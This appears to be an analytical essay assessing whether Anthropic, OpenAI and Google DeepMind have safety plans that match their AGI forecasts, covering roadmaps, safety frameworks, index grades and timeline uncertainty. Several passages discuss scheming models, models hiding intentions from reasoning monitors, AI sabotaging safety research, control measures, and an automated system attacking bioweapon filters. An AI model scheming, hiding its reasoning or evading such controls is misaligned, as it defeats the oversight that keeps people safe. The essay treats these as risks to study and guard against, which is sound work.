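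Only Amodei put a date on a safety result. In "The Urgency of Interpretability", he described interpretability research as a race against AI's growing intelligence and aimed to have tools by 2027 that could detect most problems in a model. That date is slightly later than his forecast for powerful AI. If powerful AI arrived in late 2026 and the tools in late 2027, Anthropic would spend a year using a system it could not properly inspect. He did not explain what the company would do in that year.

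"Putting up Bumpers", by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, suits a short timeline better because it doesn't require a breakthrough. Hobbhahn had also assumed that no breakthrough would come. Bowman proposed testing a model continuously with several overlapping methods, so that developers can catch and correct misalignment even if one method misses it. The proposal is still a research strategy, with no date by which the methods have to work.

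### Anthropic's dated goals

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for entry-level research. It said that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote its whole safety policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes the company's strictest promises to delay a model depend on its rivals.

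Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a single threshold for automated research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, and because the gains compound, the total would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

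By that point Anthropic plans to have completed several ambitious security projects and to keep central records of all its critical AI development, using AI systems to search them for signs of trouble. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, to be better than outside hackers at breaking its own safeguards, and to publish the results with outside review. Its recommendations for the industry go much further and include security at roughly RAND's level 4 and protection against malicious insiders, even the chief executive. Hobbhahn wanted level 4 by the time an AI could replace a top researcher. Anthropic thinks the industry should have it at about the same stage, but does not promise to reach it if other companies don't.

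The dates are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic hopes will act as a "forcing function" on its own staff. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, receive an unredacted version. According to the roadmap and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old entries, the main goals stood as follows on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
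|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic considered it met as of 8 July |
| List and cost what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
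| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check training data and alignment systematically | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with no replacement |
| Outdo outside hackers at breaking Anthropic's own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
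| Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Some of this is impressive. For the goal on breaking safeguards, Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders competing for rewards. The test covered eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic ran and graded this test itself, but it had published the criterion in February, and the system could have failed to meet it.

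The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It did this at first, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It had also promised to test its arguments for alignment thoroughly, partly by seeing whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately misaligned. It did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic has since retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most useful.

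Dropping a check that finds nothing is sensible, and Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment. But since October it has had dated goals for security, misuse and policy, and none for alignment, which is where Hobbhahn's condition about scheming would belong.

In May, Anthropic postponed its goal of building an extremely secure research environment to concentrate on more ordinary security improvements. It said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". The company had compared the time the safeguard would take with the time it thought it had, and found that the safeguard might come too late. By October it was more optimistic and planned to run some systems in isolation soon. Publishing a schedule let outsiders see this, which is the benefit critics had claimed for it.

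Anthropic faces little consequence beyond embarrassment if it misses a goal. Under the 2025 policy, it had to hold back a model if a safeguard was missing, but under the roadmap a missing safeguard usually leads only to an entry on a web page. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes the company's view that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, but also its warning that the goals are not hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

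The roadmap is still the closest any of the three companies has come to publishing a safety plan. It specifies what Anthropic wants to have ready, by when, and before which AI capability arrives. The public version does not name who is responsible for each goal or commit the company to a delay if it misses one.

### The threshold arrived before some of the safeguards

In its October roadmap, Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expected to have met most of its goals by then, but the large security goal already had a later target of July 2027.

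On 10 November Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its stock market flotation that it had reached the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared the prospectus's successive versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. Anthropic based the 10 November determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and had not seen the doubling in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

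METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had thought in early November that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold months before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already reached the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold was still ahead in July. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The threshold is a factor of 2, so the disagreement is small.

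Anthropic had therefore reached the threshold with only some of its planned measures in place. It had finished its work on breaking its own safeguards and broadly finished the first security projects. METR had reviewed the research section of Anthropic's August risk report, as it had for the February report (METR, 2026). But under the October roadmap, Anthropic had until January to finish monitoring all its critical AI development, and it had just retired its alignment goal.

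A good reply is that declaring the threshold on the basis of a forecast gave Anthropic time to finish before the models arrive. If it had waited for proof, the research it wanted to make safe would already have happened. But Anthropic has not disclosed which models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Without a date, nobody outside the company can tell whether January is early enough.

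The risk reports are much closer to safety cases than to plans. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and divides the argument into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. This is unusually candid for a company, and it means the case depends heavily on the misalignment not existing.

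At the end of November, Anthropic took steps that looked more like a response to not being ready. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and might lengthen the wait over time. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases to let safety and security measures keep up.

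These are real sacrifices for a company in a race. The six-week delay is about half of the three months that Hobbhahn's imaginary company would accept. But Anthropic decided on these steps after announcing the threshold, and the July version of its policy was still current on 2 December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called them first steps that he hoped to formalise. Until Anthropic formalises them, nobody can know in advance how long it would delay the next model or what would trigger a delay.

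### OpenAI

OpenAI has a principled reason for not planning around a date. In "How we think about safety and alignment", it said it no longer saw AGI as a single transformative moment and now expected continuous progress. According to the Future of Life Institute, that document built on OpenAI's 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond", which argued for releasing steadily more powerful systems and learning from each one. If AGI comes gradually, a company can improve its safeguards as it goes, and a plan for one year may be the wrong kind of document.

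The five principles in the later post are embracing uncertainty, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. OpenAI described how each one affects its approach, which helps explain the company's thinking, but none of the principles has a deadline.

OpenAI's argument also became harder to sustain once the company had dated targets of its own. Altman announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 in a post that also listed five layers of safety: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and system safety. He gave no date for any of the layers. Continuous progress doesn't explain why only the researcher had a date, because Altman evidently thought a date was useful for organising capabilities research.

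The Preparedness Framework makes a stronger commitment. OpenAI regularly tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and in the April 2025 version it committed to pausing development or deployment if its safeguards could not deal with the risks. This commitment would cover an automated researcher in 2028, but the framework, like other safety frameworks, doesn't show whether the needed safeguards will exist by then.

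OpenAI has also promised to keep its models' written reasoning as readable and honest as possible so that researchers can monitor it, a commitment that matters a great deal on a short timeline. It joined outside researchers in warning developers against carelessly training on this reasoning, since a model might learn to hide its intentions. Hobbhahn counted readable reasoning among the measures he considered essential, and OpenAI could begin protecting it without waiting for a breakthrough.

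Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praised OpenAI's broad risk assessment and strong external testing. They also advised the company to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely, rather than afterwards. The advice about internal use is directly relevant to the 2028 target, because an automated researcher could do most of its work inside OpenAI and might help build its successor before the company released either.

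### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's 145-page paper is the most thorough account of the technical problem that any of the three companies published in 2025. Shah and colleagues divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which come from interactions among many people and AI systems. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and handle misuse with the tests and restrictions of a safety framework.

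Developers have two lines of defence against misalignment. They first try to train a model that behaves well, then build monitoring and security into the surrounding system to limit the damage if training has failed.

The paper also fits its own forecast better than critics tend to admit. The possibility of powerful AI by 2030 shaped its choice of safeguards, although it didn't lead to a schedule. Google DeepMind had also committed to much less than Anthropic. For a company that was "highly uncertain" about the date, choosing safeguards without setting a schedule is a fairly reasonable way to prepare.

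It is harder to defend as a response to Hassabis's forecast. A 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade is high enough to justify working backwards from 2030 and asking when each defence has to be working. Shah and colleagues did not do this in the paper.

The September 2025 update to the Frontier Safety Framework filled several gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the misuse risks, widened its treatment of misalignment beyond deception, and extended its safeguards to large-scale use of models inside the company. An AI doing research for Google could therefore trigger the framework well before any public release. On paper, the coverage was now close to what a company expecting automated research would need.

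The reviewers for the 2026 index still could not tell who inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. They recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. They concluded that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened its earlier pledges to pause. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI appears to have published anything like Anthropic's list of dated goals.

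### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's reports are the best-known outside assessment of these documents. In July 2025 the institute concluded that the industry was "unprepared for its own stated goals", which nearly sums up the mismatch argument. Companies were predicting AGI within the decade, but none had scored above a D for existential safety. The institute uses that term for readiness to manage extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

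In November 2025 the institute compared the strategies of eight companies. It found "no explicit strategy" from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind explaining how they would keep AGI aligned or under control, though it credited all three with regularly updating their research and planning. It found no "quantitative safety plan" from any of the eight.

The institute used "quantitative plan" to mean one that puts numerical limits on the risk that control or alignment will fail. A company could therefore publish deadlines, name the people responsible and promise to delay its model, and still score nothing here. It could also estimate a 2% risk of losing control without ever saying when its safeguards would be ready. Shah's complaint that people in AI safety expect too much of a plan is much stronger against this requirement than against a request for deadlines.

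For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

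| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |

The other six companies all received an F for existential safety. The institute also wrote that no company "exceeds C-" in this area, which is true but misleading, since the highest grade in its own table is a D+. The best grade had risen from a D in July 2025 to a D+. With a panel this small, one slightly more generous reviewer could easily have caused that change.

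The reviewers called the companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". They particularly doubted relying on interpretability and on monitoring a model's reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". This is a fair warning about Amodei's 2027 goal, since a tool that finds most problems in a model improves safety only if the company knows how to fix the model or is willing to stop using it.

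Anthropic's D+ for existential safety is a limited measure of its planning, because a company's published strategy is only one of the four indicators behind the grade. The others cover internal monitoring and control, technical research, and support for outside researchers. Anthropic published its first dated goals more than three months before evidence collection closed, so the reviewers could have considered them. But readers can't tell from the D+ what the reviewers thought of the goals, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

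The institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose and can't verify their claims, which makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor strategy. A company with an excellent confidential plan might therefore get the same grade as a company with no plan.

The institute also campaigns on the issue it grades. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The indicator counts towards the grade for sharing information, so it can lower a company's overall grade but not its grade for existential safety. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the institute criticised Anthropic in November 2026 for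 racing towards AI that can build itself.

All this is a reason to give the letter grades less weight than the companies' own documents, but it doesn't show that the reviewers are wrong. Several are distinguished researchers, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Readers who distrust the institute entirely can still check OpenAI's five principles or Google DeepMind's 145-page document for a deadline.

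## The reply that the forecasts are too uncertain to plan by

A company criticized for leaving out deadlines can reply that it did so on purpose. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how it will work, so a detailed plan for a particular year would probably be obsolete before anyone could use it. A developer can learn more about safety from its current systems than from a schedule for a system that doesn't exist yet.

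Most of this is true, and it is a good reason not to base every plan on AGI arriving in a particular year, but a much weaker reason to delay work that takes a long time.

### What nobody knows

When a forecaster names a year, listeners rarely learn how unsure the forecaster is. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrated this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, mainly using the example of Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early AGI. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then. His median is 2030, and he gives at least a 10% chance that it will take until after 2050. Ord imagined a policymaker concluding from these figures that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, which Ord thought was a pretty good summary.

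Ord's own range is even wider. His median forecast for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out such AI within nine months.

The form of future systems is also uncertain. Shah and colleagues assumed that developers would keep using roughly today's methods, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. They gave several reasons to expect this until about 2030, but warned that many of their plans would "no longer be appropriate" if a different kind of AI replaced the current one. They also left some risks for later, including models whose goals drift as they reason and the new dangers of superintelligence. By then, more evidence might show that a worry was unfounded, and safeguards are much easier to design once developers know how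 a dangerous capability arises.

OpenAI has cited this kind of uncertainty for years. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* noted that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". By 2025 the company had made "embracing uncertainty" a principle. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that OpenAI takes incremental steps and keeps testing, "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states". The company releases each system, sees what goes wrong, and uses the lessons to make the next one safer.

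OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this seems to have worked. The company gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in specific ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught and that nobody writing a plan in January 2025 would have listed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment, started monitoring whole sequences of actions rather than single steps, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

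But a company can learn this way only from failures it can recover from. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait until someone knows how to build it safely. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought OpenAI's document subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, the document favours release even when no one knows whether a model is dangerous.

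OpenAI also didn't need to predict the failures to plan for them. It could have published a rule requiring it to suspend a model when staff found a serious failure its tests had missed, and naming the person who would decide when to restore access. That rule would be just as useful for failures nobody has thought of yet.

### A playbook, and measures for any timeline

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had a different reason for preferring the word "playbook" to "plan" when he wrote about AI in 2023. As he used the words, you need a plan when you will definitely fail unless you do several particular things, as when you start a company. He thought AI was different because humanity had a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew, though he added that this was obviously not good enough.

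Karnofsky wanted a set of measures that would each improve the odds even if people neglected the others: alignment research, standards with monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. For example, security that makes a thief spend months stealing a model is useful even if the thief succeeds. Shah later made much the same point against Hobbhahn, that a measure can be well worth taking without being strictly necessary. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic and owned significant stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he has since joined Anthropic.

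The playbook is good advice for a whole field, where thousands of people can each choose the measure that suits them. A company, unlike the field, has to decide whether to train and use its next model, and at that point it needs to know whether enough of the measures are ready. Karnofsky's example of a standard is already partly a plan. Under it, a company would not release a model that seemed able to copy itself and survive on the internet unless outside experts had attacked its security and the company had publicly explained why it believed the model was aligned. The standard contains no date, but someone still has to build the security and gather the evidence before the model is ready.

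Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in a forum post that people should choose measures that work on any timeline. She wrote that a strategy is probably too fragile if it has to change every time a new model moves the forecasts. She had seen people give up projects that might have had most of their effect around 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out to be worse. They seemed to believe that work counted only if they finished it before the median date. One reader agreed about planning for the whole range of dates, but strongly disagreed that everyone already knew what was needed.

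Elmore's argument does little to help companies, since the measure she considers robust is an indefinite pause in developing frontier models. Less drastic measures, such as better security, also suit any timeline. But a company that needs three years to improve its security still has to decide when to start.

### Why an uncertain date is a reason to start

Ord warned against two ways of misusing uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible timeline is most convenient. He compared this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also think it might not erupt. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, which Ord thinks probably won't happen until AI is already transforming the world and only crude responses are left. Amodei also acknowledged the uncertainty in January 2026, writing that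 AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined, "but we have to do the best we can to plan anyway".

A company can often avoid guessing the date by tying a safeguard to a capability level, as the safety frameworks do. If a filter takes two months to build and the company's tests give six months' warning that a model will need it, the company can wait for the warning. But a security project that takes three years has to start long before the tests detect anything, so the company has to use a forecast to decide when to begin.

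The warning time may also get shorter. Shah and colleagues assumed that AI would not suddenly leap ahead without a matching increase in computing power and research, so developers should be able to see each new level coming. They deliberately made no assumption about the time between levels, because AI could speed up the research itself. A level that would once have been three years away might then be only one year away, while builders and electricians would still need just as long to refit a data centre.

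An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters when a company starts building a safeguard. In January 2025, a hypothetical company puts the chance of AGI at 10% by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2030. This forecast is much less confident than that of Amodei, who was almost certain of powerful AI by 2030. The company wants a safeguard that takes three years to build.

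| Work begins | Safeguard ready | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | End of 2027 | 10% |
| January 2026 | End of 2028 | 25% |
| January 2027 | End of 2029 | 40% |
| January 2028 | End of 2030 | 50% |

If the company waits from January 2025 until January 2027 to start work on the safeguard, the safeguard is four times as likely to be too late. The company can see this without knowing which year AGI will arrive. If it treated 2030, its median forecast, as the deadline, it would start in January 2028, and the safeguard would have an even chance of being too late.

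A company can wait longer to start quick safeguards. If the work takes only one year, the company can start in January 2027 and face the same 10% risk as if it had started a three-year safeguard in January 2025. It can use the two years in between to learn more about what it needs. OpenAI's preference for learning as it goes therefore makes good sense for new tests and monitors, which it can build fairly quickly.

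A late start is still much better than none. Even if it starts in January 2027, the company in the example has a 60% chance of finishing in time. Ord made a similar calculation about writing a book, which he thought would take about five years to have a real effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduced the book's expected value by only a fifth. He had once thought there was no time for another book, but now thought he had overrated that argument.

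### Longer timelines and useless safeguards

The case for starting at once is much weaker if AGI is further away. Suppose every date in the example were five years later, so that the company expected a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2032 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. It could then wait until January 2030 to start its three-year safeguard and still face only a 10% risk of being late. Rushing the design in 2025 would be foolish if the company could learn a lot by 2030.

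It would probably learn a lot. Ord pointed out in 2026 that there had been no large language models nine years earlier. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. By 2035, other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leaders, so a current company's plan might no longer matter much.

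Preparing for a date that is too early can also do harm. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that governments which expected a decisive AI race to end within three years could justify almost anything to win it, including nationalising AI companies or restricting foreign researchers. His technical case against AGI by 2027 has aged badly, since he argued that language models could not reason. His warning about desperate measures is still sound, but it applies to measures that would be a mistake if AGI came late. Few people would regret a company having protected its models more than it needed to by 2028.

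A company could therefore defend a slow start by saying that it expects AGI in the late 2030s, but not while it is telling governments to expect AGI in two years.

The harder problem is that a safeguard finished on time may not suit the AI the company eventually builds. In the example, work begun in January 2025 has a 90% chance of being ready before AGI, and work begun in January 2027 has a 60% chance. Multiplying each figure by the chance that the finished safeguard is useful gives the chance that it is both ready and useful. Starting early is therefore better if the early design is more than two-thirds as likely to be useful as the later one.

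Security for a model's weights should pass this test easily. If the early version has an 80% chance of being useful and the later one 90%, starting early gives a 72% chance of having a useful safeguard in time, and starting late gives 54%. A monitor that depends on models reasoning in readable English could fail the test. If its early version has a 30% chance of being useful and its later one 70%, starting early gives 27% and starting late gives 42%, so the company should wait.

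Ord had described this trade-off in 2014, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project. He called the problem "nearsightedness" because people see distant threats so poorly that specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made exceptions for work that improves your direction, skills or resources, and for work with many stages that must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. He wasn't sure how much the last exception mattered. The experts he cited put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, so he could reasonably recommend leaving most of the specific research until later.

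These figures understate the value of starting early because they leave out the link between when AGI arrives and how useful the safeguard will be. If AGI arrives within about three years, it will probably resemble the AI that companies already have. Ord expected the main technologies of 2028 to be much the same as those of 2026. If AGI takes until 2040, it may be very different, but companies will have time to design new safeguards. A safeguard designed for today's models is therefore most likely to work if AGI arrives too soon for the company to design another. Forethought similarly judged that detailed plans using available techniques were most valuable on short timelines.

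The main weakness of this reply is that a company that doesn't know when AGI will come, or what it will look like, still knows roughly what to prepare for in the scenario that leaves it the least time.

A plan can also cover more than one kind of AI. Hobbhahn's sketch in *What's the short timeline plan?* relied mainly on monitoring if people could read a model's reasoning, and mainly on other controls if they couldn't. He also wanted companies to disclose it quickly if they found that training was making the reasoning unreadable. He called his sketch a "low-effort post", so a company with thousands of staff could presumably plan for both cases too.

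A plan also does not have to be right the first time. OpenAI says it designed its Preparedness Framework to be revised so that the framework would not "ossify" around obsolete methods, and it could do the same with a schedule. Anthropic already revises its roadmap in public.

Even an unfinished safeguard may be useful. Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that researchers could hand incomplete work to a capable AI, and that this would guide its choice of what to study better than its own judgement. He thought this could justify research that humans alone had no hope of making practical for decades. The idea is appealing for alignment theory, but less so for a half-built secure data centre. It also requires people to trust the AI that finishes the work.

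### Greenblatt's estimate

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the possibility that a company might start early, plan well and still be unable to show that its AI was safe.

He used "high-assurance safety case" to mean a thorough argument, in a form others could audit, that a company is imposing very little existential risk. He suggested a limit of 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime. He then considered AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Amodei's powerful AI. If a company built AI like this within four years, he thought the company was unlikely (less than 20%) to have made such a case.

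Security was one reason. Hobbhahn had asked only for level 4 on RAND's security scale, but Greenblatt thought the case would very likely require level 5, which means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He didn't expect any company to manage this within four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity.

The other was scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out very favourable, and even then he might put the probability that the AI was scheming at around 3%. To reach 0.25%, the company would have to reduce the remaining risk about twelvefold, which it could try to do with controls that limit what a scheming model can do. But he thought there was about a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible unless the company was willing to fall hopelessly behind its rivals.

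He also estimated, on quite optimistic assumptions, that earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of research. Five of those years would come from systems that multiplied research labour by ten, but the company would first have to show that these systems weren't sabotaging the work. Nesov's suggestion has the same difficulty.

These are one researcher's judgements. He chose the 0.25% limit himself and was sympathetic to a limit of 1%. He also said that estimates of scheming depend heavily on what people believe before they see any evidence. Someone who starts out thinking scheming is very unlikely would find a safety case much easier to make.

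If Greenblatt is roughly right, the critics have a strong complaint. If Anthropic's early 2025 forecasts had come true, the company would probably have had to stop for years or weaken its promise to hold back unsafe models. Greenblatt didn't expect any company to stop on its own just because it couldn't make a high-assurance case. Anthropic weakened its promise about a year later.

But Greenblatt's estimate is also a problem for anyone who wants companies to publish a plan that ends with proof of safety. If no company can produce that proof in four years, a critic who insists on it is in effect asking the company to stop. That may be the right demand, and MIRI does make it, but a company couldn't meet it by planning better. Greenblatt often wouldn't want a company to stop if it was notably more responsible than its competitors, because it could use its AI to reduce the danger from theirs.

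A company doesn't have to promise a risk of 0.25% in its safety plan, though. If it expects to reach level 4 security but not level 5, it can say so and publish its estimate of the resulting risk. Greenblatt thought a case for keeping the risk below 5% was more feasible, but that it would probably still need level 5. If a company was going to continue regardless, he often preferred a straightforward analysis of the risk to a safety case.

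He also guessed that companies probably would not pause if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk every year, but that at least some would if their leaders believed it was more than 50%. Even if a company does not know when it will build AGI, it can still tell the public what level of risk between those two would make it stop.

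## The reply that the forecasts are partly promotional

Holding a company to its forecast makes sense only if the company believes it, and sceptics doubt that AI companies believe theirs. Executives have strong commercial reasons to say that AGI is close, so a short forecast is weak evidence that they expect AGI soon and even weaker evidence that it will arrive soon. On this view, critics who demand a safety plan to match the forecast are wrong to treat advertising as a commitment.

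The sceptics are right that the forecasts prove little by themselves. But the companies have spent heavily on the basis of them, and the executives' short-term predictions have tended to come true months late, not decades late.

### Why sceptics discount the forecasts

A short forecast is useful to a company that needs money. Investors will pay much more for a share of a business that may soon do most of the world's office work than for one that sells coding tools. Short forecasts also attract researchers who want to be there when AGI is built, and help executives get government officials to listen. Anthropic, for example, made its firmest forecasts in advice to the White House.

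A statement is good evidence of a belief only if people without the belief would rarely make it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an executive expects AGI by 2030. If 90% of executives who expect it would say so in public, and 60% of those who don't would say so too, hearing the forecast should raise your estimate only to 60%.

The timing of the companies' warnings in June 2026 also looked suspicious. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and OpenAI announced its own filing at about the same time. According to an AFP report in The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, Anthropic was then calling recursive self-improvement plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028. Both also suggested that the whole industry might slow down together. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All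 on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion and noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous.

Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, told AFP that the offers to slow down come off to him "as pre-IPO marketing". He saw them as an attempt to calm a public backlash, and he was not talking about the AGI dates. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Either man could be right about the motive even if the executives sincerely expect AGI by 2030.

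The more careful sceptics don't need to accuse anyone of bad faith. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think of AI as "normal technology". They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt even technology that works. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates this view and contrasts it with much faster scenarios. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an executive could honestly and correctly predict a very capable system for 2027 and still be wrong about how quickly the world would have to deal with it.

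David Karpf, a media scholar who remains sceptical, accepted in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026) that AI coding tools had made "significant strides" and that programmers he respected found them useful. He called this an "interesting, but bounded, phenomenon". In his view, the wider AI future that the industry promises is still vaporware, a product that a company advertises but never ships.

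The listings can't explain why the forecasts were first made. Amodei gave his first date in October 2024, twenty months before Anthropic filed, and OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capabilities. But both companies were raising private money throughout that time, so a sceptic can fairly reply that they already had a reason to promote themselves.

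### Believing a forecast and profiting from it

Critics of the companies can answer that if the executives believe their forecasts, they should be preparing for them, and if they don't, they should withdraw the forecasts, because governments and investors are making decisions that depend on them.

Executives may believe a forecast that they also profit from. A surgeon who earns a fee for every operation may sincerely think that you need one. The fee is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't excuse the surgeon from preparing for the operation. Likewise, profiting from an AGI forecast doesn't excuse executives who believe it from preparing for AGI.

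Executives may also believe a weaker version of what they say. Suppose an executive who calls powerful AI almost certain by 2030 privately puts the chance at 40%. The executive should then correct the forecast, but the company should still have a plan, since a 40% chance of something so dangerous is far above the 10% that Hobbhahn thought was enough to require one. For exaggeration to remove the need for a plan, someone who publicly gives AGI a 50% chance, as Hassabis did, would have to believe privately that the chance was below 10%.

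Executives may also have talked themselves into their forecasts because everyone around them gains from short timelines. I would be surprised if none had, but an executive who did so would still believe the forecast.

 Outsiders should trust it less as a prediction, but the person who holds it still has the same reason to prepare.

People at the same company can also hold different beliefs. Google DeepMind's paper called powerful AI by 2030 plausible, while its chief executive gave AGI even odds by about the same date. The company then has to choose which forecast to plan by, and it can't reasonably choose the less urgent one just because the other came from an interview.

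The dilemma therefore holds even if the executives have mixed motives, unless a company's leaders privately think AGI is very unlikely in the next few years. That company would have a serious correction to make. None of the three appears to have withdrawn a forecast. Altman came closest when he gave up on the term "AGI", but he replaced it with a target set for a specific month.

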